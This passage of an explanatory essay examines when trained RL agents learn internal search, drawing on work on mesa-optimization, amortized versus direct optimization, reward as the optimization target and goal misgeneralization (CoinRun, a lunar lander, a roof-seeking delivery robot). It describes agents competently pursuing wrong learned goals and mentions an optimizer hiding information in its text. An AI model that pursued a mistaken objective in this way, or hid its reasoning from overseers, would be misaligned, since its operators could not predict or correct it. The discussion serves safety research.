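In a second theorem, a fast policy can score perfectly on the training tasks by storing all their answers, because the tasks are finite in number. It still fails on infinitely many longer tasks, which the slower policy solves. This is an extreme case of the weakness of a stored table. But the researchers designed these problems for the proofs, so the proofs don't show how often real tasks are like this.

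For the experiments, Ghugare and colleagues built a network that applies the same block of weights N times before each decision. Each step updates a memory c:

$$c_{i+1}=f_i\odot c_i+(1-f_i)\odot I_i$$

Here I is newly computed content, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and f contains numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory to keep. Raising N adds computation but no weights. Across 31 tasks, more steps usually helped, and going from one step to ten sometimes raised success as much as tenfold. The gains were small in mazes where the agent only had to join familiar routes, and larger in puzzles and object-handling tasks.

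They compared the ten-step network with a plain network that had about as many weights, and with a deep residual network that had about five times as many and used more computation. These are some of the success rates on the training tasks:

| Task | Ten steps | Residual network | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four boxes, moved to a neighboring quarter of the grid | 99.6% | 98.8% | 34.1% |
| Four boxes, two of them out of place | 98.9% | 82.5% | 64.3% |
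| Lights Out on a 4 × 5 board | 72.3% | 0.3% | 1.6% |

In Lights Out, pressing a switch also flips its neighbors. The residual network used about twice as much computation as the network that reuses its weights, so more computation can't explain the whole advantage of reusing them. Reusing the same weights seems to suit puzzles that need the same operation many times.

Ghugare and colleagues then tested the agents on tasks that needed more moves than any in training. The ten-step network beat the plain network on every task and the residual network on four. The clearest gain was on a 4 × 4 Lights Out board, where the other networks almost always failed. Another task was the diagonal task with four boxes, which DQN with an ordinary network never solved in earlier work by Bortkiewicz and colleagues.

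The box-moving agents learned by DQN, so their training targets came from Bellman backups. They still benefited from computing more at each decision. Nobody has yet looked inside these networks, so it is unclear whether the extra steps carry out a search.

Extra computation steps help mainly by increasing what the network can compute, rather than by letting a better agent collect better experience. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained a second agent on the experience of the first. An agent with five steps did far better than the one-step agent whose experience it learned from. A one-step agent trained on a five-step agent's experience did worse than a one-step agent trained on its own experience.

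Ghugare and colleagues present their results as evidence against the view that thinking is useful mainly because it draws on pretraining. But Hanna and Corrado were explaining why an agent would choose to think, and their proofs put no limit on what a policy can compute in one step. Both accounts could apply to language models. Reinforcement learning could start to favor written reasoning because of skills from pretraining, and continue to favor it because computation per token is limited.

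The extra steps help more at some points in a task than at others. Ghugare and colleagues estimated how much a five-step agent would lose by using one step for its next few moves and then returning to five. In the task with four boxes, the loss was greatest in the first half of an episode, when a mistake is hard to undo, and fell towards zero as the last boxes reached their places. An efficient agent would think more at the start and less near the end, much as the ten-state agent did halfway through its training. These agents can't do this because they run the same number of steps in every state.

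## What moving search into training means for mesa-optimization risk

Training led the Sokoban agent to start planning, even though it led the ten-state agent to stop. Whether a trained agent searches for itself therefore depends on more than whether training did the work of a search. Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple calculation of when storing answers is better than storing a search.

### A budget of bits

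They measure optimization in *bits*. One bit halves the set of options, so narrowing 1,024 policies down to one takes 10 bits. Training has P bits to spend on an agent that will face N situations, each of which needs its own policy. It can spend them on tuning the policy for each situation, but it then has to divide them N ways. It can also build a search into the agent. This costs f(x) bits once, and the search then applies x bits to whatever situation the agent is in. Each situation receives

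$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

Hubinger and colleagues assume that training arrives at the x that makes this total largest, with f(x) no greater than P. They don't specify f. Suppose that P is 1,000 and f(x) is x², so that a search twice as strong costs four times as much to build. The total then peaks at x = N/2, if training can afford it:

| Situations (N) | Search (x) | Tuning per situation | Total | Total without search |
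|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 40 | 20 | 15 | 35 | 25 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 | 1 |

With 10 situations, search hardly matters. With 1,000, the best x would be 500, but that would take 250,000 bits, which is more than the training budget. The whole budget therefore goes to search, which yields about 32 bits per situation, compared with 1 bit from tuning alone.

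A larger training budget does not remove the search. With 1,000 situations and a million bits, x rises to 500 and tuning adds another 750 bits. Extra training goes into strengthening the search until x reaches N/2, and after that it all goes into tuning. This weakens the hope that doing more of the work in training will leave the agent with less reason to search.

Choosing x² also means that the first bits of search take almost nothing to build, so some search is always worth building. This may not be true of real searches. Hubinger and colleagues point out that gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and that much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it helps at all. If a search took 100 bits to build before it did anything, so that f(x) was 100 + x², it would be worth building only for more than 20 situations.

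### How much the situations share

The calculation assumes that no two situations can use the same policy. In the online discussion of the paper by Hubinger and colleagues, one reader objected that language models are a counterexample. GPT-2 handled many tasks with a single policy for predicting text, so adding tasks made training more worthwhile.

Bellman backups also share results between situations. In the 10 × 10 grid, one set of sweeps gave the right move from every cell, because the routes from different cells overlap. In the formula, those 100 cells are therefore closer to one situation than to 100. Similarly, if 1,000 situations fall into 10 groups and one policy works for each group, N is 10, and search supplies 5 bits of the total instead of all of it.

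However, backups can share results only between states that lead to one another or to the same later states, and one Sokoban level never leads into another. Sweeps would join the millions of arrangements within a level into one problem, but each of the 900,000 levels would remain a separate problem. Only the network's ability to generalize can carry anything between levels, and in the Sokoban agent it carried a method of planning. So sharing results reduces the need for search when situations have answers in common, but may not when they have only rules in common.

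Another reader invented a game in which rules of thumb seem useless. Two players take turns adding A or B to a string. After each turn, SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input, replaces the string with one that shows no pattern. After ten turns, the first bit of the string decides who wins. If the game always starts from an empty string, it has only 2,046 later positions, and an agent can play it perfectly using a table filled in by backups. In a one-player version that starts from a random string, the table is useless because the same game practically never comes up twice. But about half of the 1,024 possible sequences of moves win, so an agent that can compute the function only has to try a few.

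The example was a reply to someone who thought a large enough collection of rules of thumb could reach any level of performance. That person then limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but admitted not knowing how to define them. The disagreement is about the effective size of N outside games, which nobody in the discussion could estimate.

The same discussion raised a doubt about the assumption by Hubinger and colleagues that f, the optimization needed to build a search, doesn't depend on N. They assume this because a search algorithm looks much the same in every environment, but useful searches contain knowledge of their domain. For example, finding the longest path through a network of one-way streets is hard in general but easy if the streets form no loops, and an agent has to know that loop-free networks are easier to benefit from the difference. The reply conceded that f will depend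 on the environment to some extent. If f rises with N, search is less attractive in varied environments than the table indicates.

Search generalizes well only if the agent also knows its options, what they lead to and how good the results are. AlphaZero, for example, has the rules of the game. One participant noted that the leading programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft did not use AlphaZero's approach. They seemed to rely mostly on what they had stored during training, unless their networks had learned to search without anyone noticing.

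### Time, length and memory

A table can never be a mesa-optimizer, but most agents use networks. Hubinger and colleagues list several features of training that could affect whether a network becomes one. A penalty on the time an agent takes to act should favor precomputed answers. For example, thinking faded from the ten-state agent's table because every thought delayed the reward.

Pressure towards a short description should favor search. For a single very long maze, a list of every turn would take a lot of space, while a program that can solve any maze is short. Training with a strong bias towards short programs might therefore produce a general maze solver, even though N is 1 and the formula above gives only half a bit of search. Hubinger and colleagues speculate that the smallest or shallowest logic circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer, because a search would make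 it larger or deeper than necessary.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) argues that gradient descent does not prefer short programs, at least in the relevant sense. A person writing a program tries to keep it short and often doesn't mind if it runs slowly. Gradient descent instead adjusts a computation of fixed size, such as 50 successive steps with 100 million multiplications in each. Any computation the network uses to compare options is unavailable for better learned rules. The essay makes an exception for environments with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes, where it says a network might learn to search. Sokoban is close to being such an environment.

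Memory between steps should help search too, because it gives the agent more time and a place to store intermediate results. The Sokoban experiments support this, although a network without memory between moves still formed plans.

A search that programmers write into the system may reduce the need for a learned one, depending on whether it still runs when the agent acts. AlphaZero searches during play, but the ChessBench network does not, so any benefit from looking ahead must come from the network itself. Using a hand-written search only in training may therefore increase the pressure to learn one. The 2022 essay adds that a network trained to imitate a search might also generalize wrongly in the same ways a search does.

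### Direct and amortized agents

In a Conjecture essay on direct and amortized optimization, Beren Millidge argues that amortized agents, which rely on stored solutions, are probably much safer than agents that search. Given enough computation, a tree search can recommend actions unlike any it has recommended before. An amortized agent can only generalize from its training data, and only as well as its network allows. More computation helps it model the data more closely, so if the data contain little unsafe behavior, more computation should make it safer. Millidge also expects fewer sudden jumps in ability, and suggests that researchers could use scaling laws to predict how such agents will behave in unfamiliar situations.

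This argument suits imitation better than value learning. An agent that copies recorded behavior will mostly stay close to it, but Bellman backups are meant to find something better than the recorded behavior. The delivery robot that joined Monday's trip to Tuesday's found a route that was in neither. One reader similarly argued that a reinforcement-learning agent with more computation would gather more experience, and that unlimited experience would include the harmful solutions a direct optimizer might find. Removing these solutions from the data could be as hard as keeping a search away from them.

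Other readers questioned whether the behavior of amortized agents is so predictable. Scaling laws describe performance on data like the training data, and nobody can list all the ways a new situation might differ. One can also describe any system as modeling a distribution, so that description alone doesn't show that a system is harmless.

There is some evidence that amortized and direct optimization behave differently. Suppose a developer has a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers. The developer can train the language model to give high-scoring answers (amortized), or have it write many answers and keep the one with the highest score (direct). A reader pointed to research in which the damage from pushing the score too far followed a differently shaped curve for each method. This doesn't establish that amortized systems are safer in general.

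Millidge accepted that training an amortized agent could create a direct optimizer inside it, but thought this would be difficult in current networks because a forward pass has a fixed length and no recurrence or branching. Readers replied that nobody knows what a direct optimizer requires, and that a language model has a form of recurrence through the text it writes. Later evidence mostly supports these replies. Leela and the Sokoban network without memory represent future moves within a single forward pass, and reasoning models now write thousands of tokens before they answer. Millidge did foresee that an optimizer might form across several passes, perhaps by hiding information in the text.

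In a 2024 comment on *Many arguments for AI x risk are wrong*, Millidge attributed most of the danger to hybrids such as AlphaGo, where search improves the stored values and the stored values guide the search. This is a narrower claim than "amortized agents are safer" because it is about the combination of search and stored values.

### Learned optimization and the role of reward

Lee Sharkey is less optimistic about what ordinary training produces. Sharkey's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (Conjecture, 2023) describes agents that learn a second learning algorithm inside the network. Even with fixed weights, such an agent can adapt to a new task by noticing which of its actions bring it closer to a reward. Sharkey lists four conditions for this: observations that correlate with reward, observations that reflect the agent's past actions, a memory, and a range of tasks.

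Most reinforcement learning meets all four. Even a single maze becomes a range of tasks if the agent starts from random positions, and an agent with no memory can sometimes use marks it leaves in the environment instead. But an agent can adapt to a task without planning. Sharkey's reason to expect planning is that the best action under uncertainty depends on what would be best in each possible version of the task, weighted by how likely that version is. An agent could work this out by simulating a few likely versions and their consequences, or it could use learned rules that approximate the answer directly. Sharkey called the evidence for planning weak and asked for someone to look inside agents like the Sokoban one. Researchers later found path channels in that agent, which considerably strengthen the case for planning.

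Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that a trained agent need not ever want reward itself. If someone presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can, the robot acquires habits and perhaps goals about trash. It may later understand that the button delivers reward, but training has never reinforced a decision to pursue the button, so there is no particular reason why it should.

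Turner treats value iteration as an exception. If backups cover every state, a large reward anywhere raises the value of all the states that lead to it, and the final policy has to pursue it. In Turner's example, if a person learned this way, the high reward of cocaine on the other side of the world would spread back to the person's current state, and they would have to travel there and take it. Turner argues that real agents avoid this because they never try everything, and an agent that did would soon destroy itself.

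That answer is less secure for an agent with a learned model, which can do backups on states it has never visited. If the model correctly predicts that pressing the button brings reward, the agent can learn to value pressing it without ever having done so. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods such as PPO, which train a policy without a model, so the essay doesn't settle what would happen with Dyna or AlphaZero.

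Turner and Sharkey could both be right about the same agent. It could learn to plan, as Sharkey expects, and plan for something other than its reward, as Turner expects. The Sokoban agent already does both in a small way.

### Whether choosing the highest Q-value is a search

Read literally, the definition of an optimizer covers an agent that takes the action with the highest Q-value. The actions are the search space, and Q is an objective that the agent explicitly represents.

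The literal reading would count every system as a search. *Some Nuance on Learned Optimisation in the Real World* observes that we can redescribe any mapping from inputs to outputs as a search for the lowest point of some function, without changing what the system does. A better test is whether assuming a search helps us predict new strategies that the agent's past actions would not suggest.

We can also measure how much selecting the agent does, in bits. Choosing one of 30 chess moves takes at most 4.9 bits, while choosing one of the 4¹⁸ paths in the 10 × 10 grid takes 36. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* similarly treats search as a matter of degree, ranging from a thermostat to programs that compare millions of candidates. On that scale, picking the action with the highest Q-value is a very small search that relies on a large precomputation.

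In the discussion of that essay, John Wentworth preferred to define a search as something that accepts many different problems and returns a plan for each. A Q-function doesn't meet this definition because it holds the answers to a single problem. That is why the agent with stored Q-values in the five-cell corridor kept walking to where the reward used to be. A tree search would have needed only a new scoring rule to adapt.

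Even if we count this as optimization, the agent is not a mesa-optimizer in the usual sense, because programmers wrote the step that picks the maximum and only the scores are learned. But the agent does act on a learned objective that may be wrong.

### A search that runs on wrong values

A wrong value estimate can work like a goal once an agent plans with it. Suppose the delivery robot's building has a roof, one move from the landing, where the robot can wait. The roof gives no reward, so its true value is 9, the value of going back down and handing over the parcel. But the robot never went there in training, and its network happens to estimate the roof's value at 20.

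If the robot follows a stored policy that hands over the parcel at the landing, the error does no harm. But if it instead searches h moves ahead and scores the end of each plan with the stored value, the error can change what it does. Handing over the parcel earns 10, while a plan that ends on the roof scores 0.9^h × 20, which is 18 for one move and 10.6 for six. The robot therefore chooses the roof if it searches up to six moves ahead. Once there, it will keep waiting if it searches up to seven moves ahead, because each new search again finds a high stored value at the end. If someone blocks the stairs, the robot can search for another way up. This is much more like pursuing a goal than a mistaken table entry would be by itself.

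Looking seven moves ahead from the landing is enough to prevent the trip, since 0.9⁷ × 20 is only 9.6. A deeper search makes real rewards count for more and the stored value for less. But it also compares more end states, and tends to pick those whose stored values are too high. If the stored values of ten equally good states have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of them will be about 1.5 too high on average. With 1,000 states, this rises to about 3.2.

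The robot can also recover if it keeps learning. Each time it waits on the roof, the backup cuts the roof's value by a tenth, so a robot that looks one move ahead leaves after seven updates. A robot with frozen weights stays, which is why search makes wrong values most dangerous when no later learning corrects them.

*Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) shows how hand-written search during training can correct some errors. The program solves training problems with a search guided by learned Q-values, then uses the results to improve those values. Dead ends get a fixed penalty. If the search reaches the goal, the return it achieved becomes a minimum for the targets along that path. This prevents values from falling too low, but it cannot correct values that are too high, the kind of error that sent the robot to the roof.

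A search's target can matter more than how long the search runs. In *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026), a planner for simulated control tasks repeatedly sampled sequences of actions and refined the best ones. On every task, two rounds with a nearby target worked better than 30 rounds with the final goal. These targets were chosen deliberately rather than arising by accident in training, but the result shows how strongly the scoring rule can shape behavior even when the world model stays the same.

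Hubinger and colleagues anticipated a connection between precomputation and wrong goals. Training can save an agent work by making it directly pursue things that tend to lead to reward, so that it doesn't have to work out what those things are. Evolution did something similar with pain. A child who cared only about having descendants would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces the chance of reproducing twenty years later, which takes much more computation than simply disliking pain.

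Value functions store the same sort of knowledge. The robot assigns the lift a value of 9 only because of what it leads to, but the value stays 9 after the office has closed. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that a penalty on computing time makes a learned search less likely, but makes any search that does arise more likely to use such substitutes for the real objective.

### Wrong goals without search

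An agent can competently pursue the wrong goal without doing any search. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The levels varied during training, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. It collected the coin slightly more often than an agent that could not see it would have.

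In another game, an agent earned a reward for opening chests, each of which required a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When keys instead outnumbered chests two to one, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was already carrying.

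Langosco and colleagues used networks with no memory, and say that their work neither demonstrates nor addresses mesa-optimization. They didn't look for a search inside the networks, so they can't rule one out. Barnett's *Malign generalization without internal search* removes this doubt with an invented example, a lunar lander that follows three rules:

1. If red ground is to the left, steer left.
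2. If red ground is to the right, steer right.
3. If red ground is directly below, descend.

The landing pad was red in training. If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, the lander flies skillfully to the crater, even though nothing in it compares plans.

Hubinger replied that an agent probably needs real optimization before its abilities are robust enough to pose a serious risk, but was quite uncertain about this. Barnett had also imagined a more capable agent whose outer set of rules calls powerful searches as tools. Hubinger would describe this agent as an optimizer whose objective changes with the situation. Barnett thought this description added nothing, since one could equally say that a calculator maximizes the probability of giving the answers it gives. The wording matters in practice because a safety test for one stable objective could miss an agent whose rules select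 the wrong task.

*Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* gives an argument closer to Hubinger's. Gillen once hoped that people could avoid the danger of wrong goals by getting useful work from systems without goals, but now thinks this hope fails for superhuman abilities, because a system that succeeds despite new obstacles must choose its actions using some model of their consequences. The robot relying on last night's table, for example, is competent only until the lift breaks down. This makes stored values a more plausible protection for limited agents in familiar settings than for very capable ones.

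More varied training often prevents the CoinRun failure. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels helped greatly. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with a different method, in which an agent kept learning in the test levels without any reward information there.

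These remedies require someone to suspect which features that occur together in training will later occur separately, or to let the agent practice in situations where they do. Neither may be possible if the first mistake is a catastrophe. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes" and considers it the most fundamental one in controlling AI systems' motivations. The problem applies to a stored policy as much as to a search.

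### Reading a tree and reading a network

An explicit search tree is easier to inspect than a stored value. A chess program that searches can print the expected moves after a queen sacrifice and the score at the end, whereas a backup keeps only the score. The robot's table lists a value of 8.1 for taking the lift but no reason for it, although in a building with three states anyone can recover the route by following the highest values from one state to the next. In Leela's network, finding traces of even the third move took a series of experiments.

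A search tree is harder to read when a network scores its final positions. AlphaZero's tree shows which line of play AlphaZero prefers, but not why the position at the end of that line is worth 0.5. A reply in the discussion of Hubinger and colleagues' paper notes that when search is hand-written, programmers at least know where the learned objective is and can train it directly towards the goal they want. If the search is learned too, they first have to find which weights represent the objective. Hubinger and colleagues caution that even a directly trained objective remains uncertain in situations unlike those in training.

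A program can also be easy to read but hard to predict. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* gives the example of a rule that halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 27, the sequence takes 111 steps to reach 1 and climbs as high as 9,232 along the way, which is hard to guess from the rule. A short search with a simple objective might surprise people in the same way, while a large network of learned rules might behave more regularly.

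Researchers can easily query stored values before an agent acts. Langosco and colleagues did this with the CoinRun agent's value head, using 950 images from the game. The values were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no clear difference. From this they could have inferred that something was wrong, but they would have mispredicted what the agent would do. The value was highest just in front of the wall at the end of the level, but when they made the wall passable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases.

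PPO uses the value head to train the policy, but only the policy chooses actions, so the two can learn different wrong goals from the same rewards. An agent that acts directly on its Q-values can't have this mismatch, because it chooses actions using the same values that researchers read.
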